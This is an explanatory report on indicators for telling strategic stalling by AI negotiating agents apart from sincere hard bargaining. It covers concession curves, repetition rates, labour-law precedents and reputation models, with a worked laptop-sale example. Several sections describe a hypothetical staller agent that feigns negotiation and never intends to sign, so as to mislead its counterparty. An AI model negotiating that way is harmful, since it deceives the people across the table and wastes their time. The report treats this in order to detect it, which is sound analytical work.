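# Indicators of strategic stalling by AI agents in automated negotiation

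## What stalling means in a negotiation between agents

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which software agents make, refuse and accept offers on behalf of people or firms. Researchers have worked on it since at least the 1990s, and since 2010 they have run a yearly contest for such agents, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). More recently, they have also had language models negotiate prices and supply contracts. An agent that refuses to concede for a long time may be waiting for a better price, or it may not intend to settle at all because its owner profits while the talks continue. The other side would want to know which, since waiting for a deal wastes time if the agent doesn't intend to settle.

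### A small price negotiation

Suppose one agent is selling a refurbished laptop and another wants to buy it. Under the alternating-offers protocol, the seller names a price, the buyer accepts or answers with its own price, and the turn passes back. *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021) uses a version in which an agent can make an offer, accept the last one or walk away. The session ends when the agents agree, one walks away or the deadline arrives. In this example, the deadline is 100 rounds of one ask and one answer each, and prices run from $500 to the seller's list price of $900.

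Each agent scores a price *p* with its own utility function, usually from 0 to 1. Suppose the seller's utility is (*p* − 500)/400, so $900 is worth 1 and $700 is worth 0.5. The buyer's is (1,000 − *p*)/500, so $900 is worth 0.2 and $700 is worth 0.6. If the talks fail, the seller can sell the laptop to a dealer for $600, and the buyer can get the same model elsewhere for $950. Each side's reservation value is the utility it gets without a deal, which is 0.25 for the seller and 0.1 for the buyer. Neither should accept less. Any price above $600, up to the full list price, leaves both better off than no deal.

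Delay may also reduce the value of a deal. With a discount factor of 0.99 per round, a deal loses 1% of its remaining value each round. Fifty rounds of delay multiply the value by 0.99^50, about 0.605, so a sale at $700 is worth 0.30 to the seller instead of 0.5. After 69 rounds it is worth slightly less than 0.25, and the seller would do better with the dealer, provided the dealer's offer has not lost value in the meantime.

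Fully informed agents would agree without waiting. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) begins with the shortest cases, treating the gains from a deal as a pie that shrinks by the discount factor δ each round. If there is only one round, the agent that moves first asks for the whole pie, and the other accepts because refusing would leave it with nothing. If there are two rounds, the second agent could refuse the first offer and take the whole pie in the last round, when it has shrunk to δ. The first agent therefore offers it δ at once and keeps 1 − δ. With δ at 0.9, the first agent gets 0.1, the second gets 0.9, and they sign in round one. A long standoff therefore needs an explanation from outside this model. Usually it is something that one side does not know about the other, such as its deadline, its reservation value or, most relevant here, whether it wants a deal.

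### Stalling and patient sincere bargaining

An agent is stalling when it deliberately prolongs a negotiation because it gains from delay or from the lack of a deal, and not from better terms. An agent is bargaining patiently and sincerely when it holds out for better terms but is willing to sign, before the deadline, some available deal that is better than none. In both definitions, "better terms" means better terms from this counterpart in this negotiation. Otherwise, almost any staller could claim to be waiting for an improvement.

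The closest match in research on human bargaining is *False Negotiations* (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2013), which studies parties that negotiate with no intention of reaching an agreement. In one case, a company dislikes a government regulator's demands and knows that the official will soon leave office. It keeps negotiating but hampers the talks to prevent an agreement, hoping that the successor will be more lenient. If it walked out, the government might legislate or reach an agreement with a competitor.

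That double need distinguishes a staller from an agent with a very high reservation value. Let *r*(*t*) be the utility of ending without a deal at time *t*. For the laptop seller above, *r* is 0.25 whenever the talks break down. Suppose the seller's owner is about to launch a newer model with a high profit margin. A buyer who is still haggling on launch day will probably buy the new model, while a buyer who is refused today will go to a rival shop. Walking out in round 1 is still worth 0.25 to the seller, but keeping the buyer talking until the end is worth 1.05, as much as a sale at $920. So *r* rises with time and ends above the utility of every price under negotiation. An agent whose *r* was high from the start would have no reason to keep talking.

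Glozman and colleagues used payoffs like these in an experiment. They paired 38 students as a high-tech company and a government agency, and had them negotiate by instant message in three 20-minute sessions over a week. The payoffs rewarded some company negotiators for reaching an agreement and others for failing to reach one, though the worst outcome for the second group was a breakdown that sent the agency to a competitor. Nobody told the students which tactics to use, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the incentives. A designer could make a software agent stall in the same way, by changing only its payoffs.

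A party may not want to sign even when a price suits both sides on paper. In *Negotiation Impasses*, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022) classify failed negotiations by whether both parties wanted the impasse (wanted), only one did (forced) or neither did (unwanted). When they asked people about their latest negotiation that had ended without agreement, 17% described a wanted impasse, 39% a forced one and 44% an unwanted one. A staller produces forced impasses, but so does a party that finds a better offer elsewhere. The large share of unwanted impasses is a reason not to assume bad faith whenever a negotiation fails.

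A failed negotiation is only modest evidence of stalling if stallers are rare. In an experiment reported in *Insincere Negotiations*, Kang (2018) assigned some buyers to negotiate without the aim of reaching a deal. When sellers had no reason for suspicion, sincere buyers reached agreement in 61.1% of cases and insincere ones in 15.6%. Negotiations therefore failed in 38.9% of cases with sincere buyers and 84.4% with insincere ones, so failure was only about twice as likely with an insincere buyer. Glozman and colleagues allow for insincere buyers who reach agreement, since a false negotiator can turn sincere on receiving an unexpectedly good offer. A sincere negotiator can also discover midway that delay is more advantageous, so an agent may be stalling for only part of a negotiation.

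### Using the other side's deadline

Some agents wait because waiting hurts the opponent. Suppose the laptop buyer needs a machine by Friday and the seller has a month. The seller can hold out for $900 until the buyer accepts on Thursday evening. In the terms used here, the seller is a hard but sincere bargainer rather than a staller, even though it prolongs the talks on purpose and gains from the delay. It delays only to get a better price, and it would have signed at $900 on Monday.

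Theory suggests that holding out until a deadline can be ordinary behaviour. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) analyses agents that divide a fixed sum and keep their deadlines private. In the only sequential equilibrium outcome, both agents wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent facing it concedes everything. A sequential equilibrium requires each agent's strategy to be optimal at every point given what it believes. An early compromise offer fails because it reveals that the sender is short of time, so the recipient does better by waiting. In most cases the discount factor makes no difference to the payoffs. An observer therefore cannot assume that a sincere agent will begin to concede early because it loses value by waiting.

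*Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) defines stalling differently. It models two players who each push a favourite alternative while both lose from every moment of delay. If time runs out, a coin flip decides. A player whose favourite is actually of lower quality concedes with some probability early on, then stops conceding once the deadline is near enough. The paper calls this period without concessions stalling if the player concedes at the very end, and deadlock if it holds out through the deadline. By that usage, the Friday-deadline seller is stalling if it gives in at the last moment and in deadlock if it never moves, whatever its motive. The distinction is useful for deciding how long a deadline should be. More time hurts the players in the stalling case, because they would have agreed at the deadline anyway, and helps them in the deadlock case, because it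 lengthens the early phase in which concessions still happen. This advice does not apply to an agent that profits from delay, since an extension would give it more of what it wants.

A designer who cares about wasted time may also see no need to consider motive. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that bargain on a user's behalf. From the fifth turn on, its simulated counterparty walks away after two consecutive proposals that lie beyond anything it could accept by more than 15% of the scenario's scale. The rule is meant to penalize extreme opening demands and stalling, and it applies whether or not the agent hopes to gain by them.

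This report distinguishes stalling from hard bargaining by whether the agent is willing to sign, because the remedies differ. A buyer can end a standoff with a hard bargainer by paying its price, but no payment the buyer can afford will end a standoff with a staller. There is still a fair case for grouping the two, since the opponent loses the same hours either way and ordinary speech would call both delaying tactics. Willingness to sign is also harder to observe than delay.

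### Three indicators, and two ways to count time

Concession timing describes when an agent gives ground. It compares the utility to the agent of each offer it makes with the share of the time before the deadline that has passed. The concession rate summarizes the same series as a single number for the total ground given, from 0 for none to 1 for everything. Utility is easy to calculate when the only issue is price. When a contract has several issues, an observer rarely knows how the agent weighs them and has to estimate its utility, so the observer can miss a real concession.

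Repetition rate is the share of an agent's offers that it had already made earlier in the same negotiation. Calculating it requires only the log of offers, not knowledge of anyone's preferences. If an agent sends ten offers and six repeat earlier ones, its repetition rate is 0.6.

Deadline-edge behaviour is what an agent does in the last few per cent of the available time or rounds. Observers look for a sudden drop in price, an acceptance, or a change in how quickly the agent answers. Glozman and colleagues predicted that false negotiators would harden their positions in this final stage, while sincere ones would soften theirs and speed up.

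People also leave other traces. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in its account of the Glozman experiment, lists rambling about unrelated issues, pleading constraints, and handing over at the end to a representative with no authority to agree. It passes on the researchers' advice to read such behaviours together, as a "syndrome". A single behaviour can mislead. Kang recorded as much rambling from sincere buyers as from insincere ones (51 each), but far more irrelevant questions from the insincere (63 against 15). Agents built on language models may leave such traces because they write messages along with their offers, while agents that exchange only prices do not.

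All three indicators depend on how time is counted. *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* notes that a deadline can be a number of rounds or an amount of wall-clock time. An agent can stall in different ways under each. Under a limit of 100 rounds, answering slowly does not reduce the opponent's chances to make offers, so an agent can waste rounds only by making offers that bring the two sides no closer to agreement. Under a limit of 200 seconds, it can also stall by answering slowly. If each side takes one second per turn, 100 rounds fit. If the seller takes nine seconds and the buyer still takes one, only 20 fit, so the delay alone removes four-fifths of the buyer's chances to make an offer.

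The switch also affects the measurements. A seller that never changes its price has a repetition rate of 99% over 100 rounds but 95% over 20, though it is equally stubborn in both cases. Response time in seconds is itself an indicator, and Glozman and colleagues expected false negotiators to take longer to reply and to make their opening bids. But a software agent may reply slowly only because it has a heavy computation to run or its server is busy.

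### Three sellers with the same offers

The laptop example, with 100 rounds and no discounting, needs one change to its protocol. When the buyer accepts a price, the sale becomes binding only after the seller confirms it. The buyer first offers $600 and raises its offer by $10 every ten rounds. Three different agents could be the seller, and each asks $900 in each of the first 80 rounds.

The Boulware agent belongs to a standard family of negotiating programs that concede almost nothing until late and then concede fast. Its price follows a formula fixed in advance (here, $900 minus $300 times the elapsed fraction of the time raised to the twentieth power, rounded to the nearest $10), and first drops in round 82. It accepts any offer at least as good as the one it is about to make. The Hardliner always repeats the best price for itself, but it would confirm a sale at $900 in any round. The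 staller, whose owner is waiting for the product launch, would not confirm any sale.

| | Boulware agent | Hardliner | Staller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price asked, rounds 1–80 | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Repetition rate after round 80 | 98.75% | 98.75% | 98.75% |
| Price asked in round 90 | $860 | $900 | $900 |
| Price asked in round 95 | $790 | $900 | $900 |
| Outcome | Signs at $690 in round 99 | No deal | No deal |
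| Concession rate at the end | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Repetition rate at the end | 87% | 99% | 99% |
| If the buyer accepts $900 in round 50 | Confirms | Confirms | Does not confirm |

(The concession rate here is the ground given as a share of the $300 between the list price and the dealer's $600.)

By round 80, the buyer has learned nothing from the long record of offers about which of the three sellers it faces. All three would have made exactly these offers, so the buyer should still give each explanation the same odds it did at the start. No statistical test on the offers can help, because its result would be the same for all three. Strategic agents, not only crude programs, can produce a flat record. In one equilibrium of the bargaining model in *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025), a proposer who alone knows when the deadline has arrived makes its own preferred offer in every period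 and considers giving way only in the last.

The buyer can recognise the Boulware agent in the final twenty rounds, when its price falls, and the sale at $690 confirms the identification. The repetition rate helps less than one might expect, since even this agent repeats itself 87% of the time. The Hardliner and the staller both keep asking $900 through round 100, so their lists of offers are identical, and both negotiations fail. In the terms of Schweinsberg and colleagues, the Hardliner's failure is an unwanted impasse, because a sale at $900 would have left both sides better off, while the staller's is a forced one.

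The buyer can tell a Hardliner from a staller only by accepting an offer. If the buyer accepts $900, the Hardliner confirms and the staller has to find an excuse not to. This test is expensive, since the buyer may end up paying $900 for a laptop that a Boulware agent would have sold it for $690. The test also depends on the confirmation step. Under the strict protocol, an acceptance closes the deal at once, so a staller would be safe only if it asked for more than the buyer could ever agree to pay. A sincere but badly informed Hardliner might ask for the same impossible price, and then the buyer couldn't use an acceptance to tell the two apart.

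## The Boulware tactic and its concession curve

The Boulware agent in the laptop example is named after Lemuel Boulware, a vice president of the American manufacturer General Electric. After the company gave in to a damaging strike in 1946, he urged a new approach to wage bargaining. As Judge Kaufman (1969) described it in *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company*, General Electric asked its local managers what employees wanted, worked out what it could afford, and advertised the resulting package to workers and the public as a "fair, firm offer". The company kept nothing back to trade later. It would change the package if the union pointed out facts it had overlooked, but not because the union objected or went on strike.

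In 1960 the company presented its offer at the end of August, changed little of it, and sat out a three-week strike in October until the union accepted. Four days before the strike, a union negotiator suggested moving some of the money already on offer into unemployment benefits. The company's chief negotiator replied that "we would look ridiculous" to change so late.

An automated Boulware agent concedes as the deadline arrives, but General Electric did not, so the company was closer to what this report calls a Hardliner. It wanted a contract on its own terms and would have signed one on the first day, so it was not stalling.

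### How US labour law judges firmness

General Electric nevertheless lost in court. In *General Electric Co* (1964), the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, found that a party with a take-it-or-leave-it attitude breaks its duty to bargain in good faith even if it wants an agreement. The Board relied on the company's whole course of conduct, which included withholding cost information, approaching local union branches separately and campaigning against the union among its own members. Kaufman's court upheld the decision. He wrote that real concessions would strongly suggest good faith, though a lack of them would not prove bad faith, and he found little substance in most of the concessions General Electric claimed to have made. Judge Friendly, dissenting in part, would have required a desire not to reach an agreement. Under his standard, which is the closest to stalling as defined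 here, General Electric would not have been found to have bargained in bad faith.

US lawyers call it "surface bargaining" when a party negotiates with no intention of agreeing. A recent case shows what evidence they use. Childs (2025), in *District Hospital Partners, L.P. v. National Labor Relations Board*, reviewed 30 bargaining sessions between a Washington hospital and a union representing about 150 hospital employees. For fourteen months the hospital held to three demands: near-total management control over working conditions, a ban on strikes, and no binding arbitration of disputes. Insisting on a position is lawful in itself, but it counted against the hospital that the three demands together would have left employees with fewer rights than they had without a contract. The hospital had also offered arbitration for dismissals in January 2017 and withdrawn the offer in March.

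In utility terms, the hospital kept making offers below the union's reservation value. A negotiating agent can check for the same pattern because it knows its own reservation value, even when it knows nothing about the opponent's. The laptop buyer, who can get the same model elsewhere for $950, would have reason to be suspicious if the seller asked $1,000 in every round. The buyer would have more reason if it had explained the problem, as the union did in writing in May 2017, and the price still didn't change.

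Even with a complete record, people disagree. In 2021, a divided Board found that the hospital's conduct was lawful hard bargaining. It withdrew that decision after learning that one member had a financial interest in the hospital's parent company, and a new panel reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. Childs upheld the second decision under a standard that requires judges to accept the Board's choice between two fairly conflicting views, even if they would have chosen differently.

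### The formula

In 1998, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, turned the idea of late concession into a formula. They were building agents that would negotiate over services inside British Telecom, such as the design of a customer's network, and that often had hard deadlines. Their "time-dependent tactics" set each offer according to how much time has passed. Expressed as a target utility, the rule is:

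target(*t*) = Pmin + (Pmax − Pmin) × (1 − F(*t*)), where F(*t*) = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *t*^(1/*e*)

Here *t* is the share of the available time that has passed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. Pmax is the highest utility the agent will ask for, and Pmin is the lowest, which it reaches at the deadline. In the original version, Pmin is the reservation value. F(*t*) is the share of the distance between Pmax and Pmin that the agent has conceded by time *t*. The constant *k* is the share it concedes in its first offer, so an agent with *k* = 0 opens at Pmax.

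The remaining parameter, *e*, controls the shape of the curve. With *e* = 1, the agent concedes at a steady pace. With *e* above 1, it is a Conceder, which makes most of its concessions early, and with *e* below 1, it is a Boulware agent. The seller in the laptop example used *k* = 0 and *e* = 0.05, which gives the exponent of 1/0.05 = 20 in its price formula.

The table gives the target utility for three Boulware agents, with *k* = 0, Pmax = 1 and Pmin = 0, and for a Hardliner.

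| Share of time passed | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.05 | *e* = 0.02 | Hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.672 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.410 | 0.878 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.226 | 0.642 | 0.923 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.049 | 0.182 | 0.395 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first entry is 1 − 0.5^(1/0.2) = 1 − 0.5^5 = 1 − 0.031 = 0.969. For *e* = 0.02, the exponent is 50. When 90% of the time has passed, 0.9^50 is only 0.005, so the target is still 0.995. At 99%, 0.99^50 is 0.605, so the target has fallen to about 0.40.

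Solving the formula for time shows how long an observer has to wait for a concession. With *k* = 0, an agent has conceded a share *x* of its range at time *x*^*e*. An agent with *e* = 0.2 has conceded 5% after 55% of the time, while one with *e* = 0.02 takes until 94%, or 188 seconds into a 200-second session. If the session has only ten rounds, the second agent's target is 0.995 in round nine and 0 in round ten, so only its last offer distinguishes it from a Hardliner. An observer who gives up on such an agent at 90% of the time dismisses a sincere bargainer that was about to concede its whole range.

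The agent accepts any offer at least as good as its own next one, so it is willing to sign a deal throughout the negotiation. If Pmin is its reservation value, it will eventually accept any deal that is better than none. Faratin and colleagues point out that an offer the agent refuses today may become acceptable tomorrow just because time has passed.

A staller could use the same curve with a different Pmin. Suppose it knows that the laptop buyer cannot pay more than $800. It can lower its price from $900 to $850 in the last twenty rounds, following the Boulware curve, without risking a sale. A late concession is therefore good evidence of sincerity only if it brings the price down to one the buyer can pay. Kaufman applied similar caution to General Electric's concessions.

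Conversely, a narrow range can make a sincere agent's concession easy to miss. In a footnote, Faratin and colleagues add that Boulware tactics presume a narrow range of values, so the final offer differs little from the first. Such an agent may have only $20 to concede at the deadline, which would be especially hard to notice in a contract with several issues.

### When it makes sense to concede late

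An agent that concedes late needs to know when the talks will end. Suppose the laptop buyer can pay at most $800 and has to buy by round 80, but the seller believes it has 100 rounds. The seller plans to come down to $790 in round 95, but the buyer will have left by then. They fail to trade, though both would have gained from a sale at $750. The record shows 80 identical demands and no deal, exactly as it would if the seller were a Hardliner. *An agenda-based framework for multi-issue negotiation* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2004) gives a similar example with two extreme Boulware agents, which agree close to the deadline only if both time their final price for the same moment.

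The tactic also depends on a deal losing little value over time. The Boulware seller in the laptop example sold at $690 in round 99, a sale worth 0.475 to the seller without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.999 per round, the sale is still worth about 0.43. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth only 0.18, less than the 0.25 the seller could have had from the dealer at the start. A seller with a factor of 0.99 would be foolish to use this curve unless it expected the buyer to give in much sooner.

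The third condition is that the opponent may concede first. The laptop buyer raised its offer from $600 to $690 while the seller waited, so waiting gained the seller $90. A more patient seller, with *e* = 0.02, would have sold at the same $690 one round later. Waiting gains nothing against a buyer that never raises its offer.

Fatima and colleagues work out the best curve for a buyer, which depends on whose deadline comes first and whether the buyer gains or loses by delay. If the seller is certain to run out of time first, the buyer never has to offer more than the seller's reservation price, because the seller will come down to it. If the buyer's deadline comes first, a buyer that gains by delay should use an extreme Boulware curve, holding its opening price and moving to its reservation price only at the deadline. A buyer that loses by delay should instead offer its reservation price almost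 immediately, because the seller will not settle for less before the buyer's deadline and holding out would only delay the agreement.

The buyer that gains from a later agreement is a borderline case of stalling. It waits partly because delay itself is worth something to it, but it prefers any deal in the zone of agreement to none and will accept a good enough offer early. A company that would rather start paying for a service next month might bargain this way. Its record would show the same late drop as that of an agent waiting only for a better price, so the drop shows that the agent was willing to sign but not why it waited.

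This advice conflicts with Sandholm and Vulkan's result, in which agents wait until the first deadline whatever their discount factors. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, attribute the difference to the opening offers in the two models. It probably also matters that agents in the 2004 paper never revise their beliefs during the talks, so an early concession does not reveal a short deadline, whereas it does in Sandholm and Vulkan's model. Real opponents learn from offers, so waiting makes more sense than the 2004 paper suggests.

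### Choosing the exponent

Faratin and colleagues let an agent combine several tactics and change their weights during the talks, for example by moving smoothly from a Boulware curve to a Conceder curve as time runs out. They do not recommend one value of *e*, and no single exponent would fit the offers of such an agent. Faratin and colleagues also define a second family of curves, in which F(*t*) equals *k* raised to the power (1 − *t*)^*e*. For small *e*, agents using this family wait longer before they concede than on the original curve. With *k* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.2, the target after 90% of the time is 0.37 on the original curve and 0.77 on this one. One therefore needs to know which family an agent uses to interpret its value of *e*.

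*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) simulates a broker that hires carriers to move loads, and sets the broker's exponent from the size of the bargaining range. The exponent is 3 divided by the percentage gap between the lowest rate and the broker's current target rate. A gap of 1% gives an exponent of 3, so the broker concedes quickly to secure a truck. A gap of 7.5% gives 0.4, and the broker holds firm because there is more money to save. By contrast, the footnote by Faratin and colleagues associates Boulware tactics with a narrow range.

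In the paper's 21,000 simulated negotiations for each strategy, a Boulware broker with a fixed exponent of 0.6 reached agreement in 66.0% of cases and saved 72.2% of the price range when it did. A Conceder with an exponent of 2 agreed more often, in 72.3% of cases, but saved only 63.6%. If a failed negotiation counts as a saving of zero, the averages are 48% and 46% of the range, so most of the Boulware broker's advantage disappears. A broker that badly needs a truck would prefer the Conceder. An exponent of 0.6 is mild, since such an agent has already conceded almost a third of its range halfway to the deadline, so the comparison is weak evidence about the extreme curves in the table above.

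Adapting the exponent did not improve the overall result either. The adaptive broker reached agreement in 65.1% of cases and saved 69.0%, while a broker that conceded at a steady pace reached agreement in 68.4% and saved 69.1%. But the adaptive broker never retracted an offer, while the steady one did so an average of 0.165 times per negotiation in response to shifting market prices. Nguyen and colleagues warn that carriers read a retraction as bad faith, and the labour ruling on the hospital treated an unexplained retraction the same way. In these simulations, however, the retractions came from sincere agents whose price estimates had changed.

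Other researchers calculate the best sequence of offers directly, without the exponent. In *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024) assume that the agent has an estimate of how likely the opponent is to accept each possible deal, and that these chances do not change over time. In their example of choosing a restaurant, sushi is worth 0.9 to the proposer and has a 20% chance of acceptance, Italian food is worth 0.5 with a 40% chance, and fast food is worth 0.3 with a 90% chance. With time for one proposal and nothing to fall back on, fast food is the best offer, with an expected utility of 0.27. If the proposer can fall back on a frozen meal worth 0.2, sushi becomes the best offer, with an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34.

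An agent with several proposals should make its chosen offers in descending order of value to itself. With two proposals and the frozen meal as its fallback, by the same calculation it should offer sushi and then Italian food, for an expected utility of 0.436. The agent concedes because it is running out of proposals, and it asks for more when its fallback is better. An agent that makes high demands may therefore be holding out sincerely because it has a good alternative elsewhere.

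### Opposite labels for the same curve

The formula is written differently across papers, so exponents can't be compared directly. Faratin and colleagues call the parameter β and use 1/β as the power, so a small β means late concession. Fatima and colleagues call it ψ in their 2004 paper, where they associate higher values with conceding sooner in a footnote, then describe very high values as extreme Boulware in the next sentence. Nguyen and colleagues use 1/β for their broker but write the power directly for the carriers it faces. Their "Deadline Exploiter" carrier follows *t*^5, which is *e* = 0.2 in the notation used here. Their "Hardliner" follows *t*^3 and does concede, unlike the Hardliner in the table.

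A reader who mistakes the 5 in *t*^5 for the value of *e* will misjudge the agent's target by a wide margin. Halfway through the available time, an agent with *e* = 0.2 still has a target of 0.97, while one with *e* = 5 has already dropped to 0.13.

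## How long sincere bargainers wait: reputation models and human deadline experiments

The Boulware formula specifies when an agent concedes, but not why a sensible agent would wait that long. Economists have tried to derive waiting from incentives, starting from a model in which nobody waits. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two fully informed parties take turns proposing how to split a pie that shrinks by a factor δ each round, with no deadline. If a proposer can expect a share *x*, a party that refuses today and proposes tomorrow can expect δ*x* in today's terms. The proposer therefore offers δ*x* and keeps *x* = 1 − δ*x*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the first proposer keeps 0.53 of the pie, the other party accepts 0.47, and the talks end in round one.

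### Waiting to show strength

Delay can make sense when one party knows something the other does not. Suppose the laptop seller's fallback is either the dealer's $600 or another customer's $800, and the buyer does not know which. The buyer would pay $700 to a seller with the weak fallback and $850 to one with the strong fallback. Each seller values a deal by how much the price exceeds its fallback, and that gain shrinks by 1% a round.

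The weak seller gains $100 by selling at $700 today. If it waited 92 rounds to get $850, the delay would shrink its $250 gain to about $99, so it does better to sell now. The strong seller would lose money at $700 and still gains about $20 from the late sale. A refusal that lasts 92 rounds is therefore credible evidence of a strong fallback, because a weak seller would do worse by imitating it. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites several models in which a party in a strong position signals it by delaying agreement.

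The signal fails if the buyer draws its conclusion too early. If the buyer decides after ten rounds that a weak seller would already have sold, and pays $850 at once to save time, then a weak seller would gain $226 by also refusing for ten rounds. Starkov (2022), in *Only Time Will Tell*, credits the general objection to Admati and Perry (1987) and works out what signalling is still possible when nobody can commit to future actions. In each short period, the weakest type gives up with some probability and otherwise behaves exactly like the stronger types, so the buyer's belief that it faces a strong seller grows a little with every refusal.

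Starkov also finds that, when there are finitely many types, the observer can learn only about the weakest one and cannot distinguish the stronger types from each other. The result assumes a sender that always gains from a better reputation, so it may not cover every staller, but it fits the laptop staller fairly well, since that seller wants the buyer to think it has a strong fallback. The buyer could conclude from a long refusal that the seller is not weak, but could not tell whether it would ever sell.

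### The concession hazard

Delay can also arise when both parties' valuations are common knowledge. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), neither party knows whether the other is flexible or stubborn. Each is stubborn with a small probability *z*. A stubborn party always demands the same share, accepts any offer that gives it at least that share and rejects everything else. A flexible party can imitate a stubborn one in the hope that the other side gives in first.

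Suppose party 1 demands a share *a*₁ of the pie, party 2 demands *a*₂, and *a*₁ + *a*₂ > 1. Abreu and Gul prove that, if both sides can make offers often enough, the details of the protocol stop mattering and the talks become a war of attrition, in which each party either repeats its demand or gives in completely. A compromise offer would reveal that its sender is flexible, and a party known to be flexible has to give in at once to one that may still be stubborn. So even a flexible party repeats the same offer until it concedes in a single step.

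The chance per unit of time that a party gives in, provided it has not done so already, is its hazard. (Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, estimates such rates from records.) To find party 1's hazard, *h*₁, consider what party 2 gains and loses by waiting a moment longer:

- By giving in now, party 2 would get 1 − *a*₁. Waiting delays that payment, at a cost per unit of time of *r*₂(1 − *a*₁), where *r*₂ is party 2's discount rate.
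- Party 1 may give in meanwhile. Party 2 would then get *a*₂ instead of 1 − *a*₁, an improvement of *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1. The expected gain per unit of time is *h*₁(*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1).

In equilibrium these must be equal. If waiting were strictly better, party 2 would not give in at that moment, and if it were strictly worse, party 2 would have given in already. Setting them equal gives

*h*₁ = *r*₂(1 − *a*₁)/(*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1).

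The rate at which party 1 concedes (its hazard) depends on party 2's impatience, not party 1's. The more party 2 loses by waiting, the higher that rate must be to keep party 2 in the contest.

Suppose two parties each demand 0.7, with a discount rate of 0.1 per round (a discount factor of about 0.905) and a 5% chance of being stubborn. Each party's hazard of conceding is 0.1 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.075, or roughly a 7.5% chance per round. The probability that a given party is still holding out at time *t* is e^(−0.075*t*). Since stubborn parties never concede, that probability cannot fall below 5%. It reaches 5% at *t* = −ln(0.05)/0.075, or about 40 rounds, by which time every flexible party has conceded.

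The survey chapter *Reputational Bargaining* gives the probability that a party still holding out is stubborn as *z* divided by the share of all parties, stubborn or not, that would have held out this long.

| Round | Probability that a party would still be holding out | Probability that it is stubborn, if it is | Share of standoffs still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 47% | 11% | 22% |
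| 20 | 22% | 22% | 5% |
| 30 | 11% | 47% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 5% | 100% | 0.25% |

Half of the standoffs end within five rounds because either party can end one. Levin (2006), in teaching notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, points out that the probability of permanent disagreement is only *z*², here 0.25%, because both parties must be stubborn. Almost all the loss in this model therefore comes from delay rather than failure to agree.

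When the parties are unequal, the weaker one sometimes gives in at the very start. If party 1's discount rate is 0.2 instead of 0.1, party 2's hazard doubles to 0.15, and party 2 would establish its stubbornness in 20 rounds while party 1 still needed 40. Abreu and Gul show that the two reputations must instead reach certainty at the same moment. Otherwise, a flexible party 1 would give in as soon as party 2 was certainly stubborn, and party 2, expecting this, would stop conceding shortly before, which contradicts its constant hazard. Party 1, weaker because it is less patient, must therefore give in at the start often enough that its reputation catches up when it does not. With Levin's formula, it gives in at the start with a probability of 78%. If it does not, any later concession comes within the first 20 rounds, and two stubborn parties still never agree.

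### How far the 40-round limit can be trusted

In Abreu and Gul's model, a party that is still holding out after 40 rounds is certainly stubborn, but it is not necessarily stalling. It would sign at its own price in any round, like the Hardliner with its $900 laptop. The certainty also depends on the model having only two types, flexible and stubborn. Suppose instead that 94% of sellers are flexible, 5% are stubborn and 1% are stallers. Once all the flexible sellers have given in, one in six of those remaining is a staller. The probability of stalling has then risen from 1% to 17%, and further waiting will not raise it because neither remaining type ever concedes.

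The limit also depends heavily on how much the parties demand. It falls to 15 rounds if both demand 0.6 of the pie, which leaves only a fifth in dispute, and rises to 240 if both demand 0.9. An observer using the model therefore has to consider how far apart the demands are before deciding that a standoff has lasted suspiciously long.

Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears as stubborn parties become very rare, but Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, show that it can persist when the buyer cannot observe the seller's production cost. The buyer may offer a price between the two possible costs. A high-cost seller would lose money by accepting, so it can safely refuse and demand the whole surplus. The trade must then come late, because otherwise a low-cost seller would make the same demand. This delay occurs only if the two costs are far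 enough apart and the low cost is likely enough. A seller that holds out in these conditions may be sincerely refusing a price below its cost.

The constant hazard rate is no more robust. When Ekmekci and Zhang (2021) let the parties issue ultimatums that force a resolution, the rate at which disputes end jumps and drifts over time. A negotiation in which either side can go to court or call in an arbitrator might behave this way, so an observer shouldn't treat a departure from a constant rate as a sign of bad faith.

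People seem to imitate stubborn opponents, as the theory assumes. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) implemented Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory, with obstinate types built into the game. Subjects copied those types, and the results agreed qualitatively with the theory. This supports the motive for holding out, but qualitative agreement is not enough to justify applying a 40-round cut-off to people.

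### What people do near a deadline

Unlike the war of attrition above, most real negotiations have a deadline. Gneezy and colleagues cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. These late settlements may not reflect sincere bargaining, because a defendant may profit from paying late. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because participants earn nothing by delaying. From earlier experiments, including those that Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker published in 1988, Gneezy and colleagues conclude that changes in the bargaining conditions affect the clustering of agreements near the deadline far less than they affect other features of the outcome, such as the terms.

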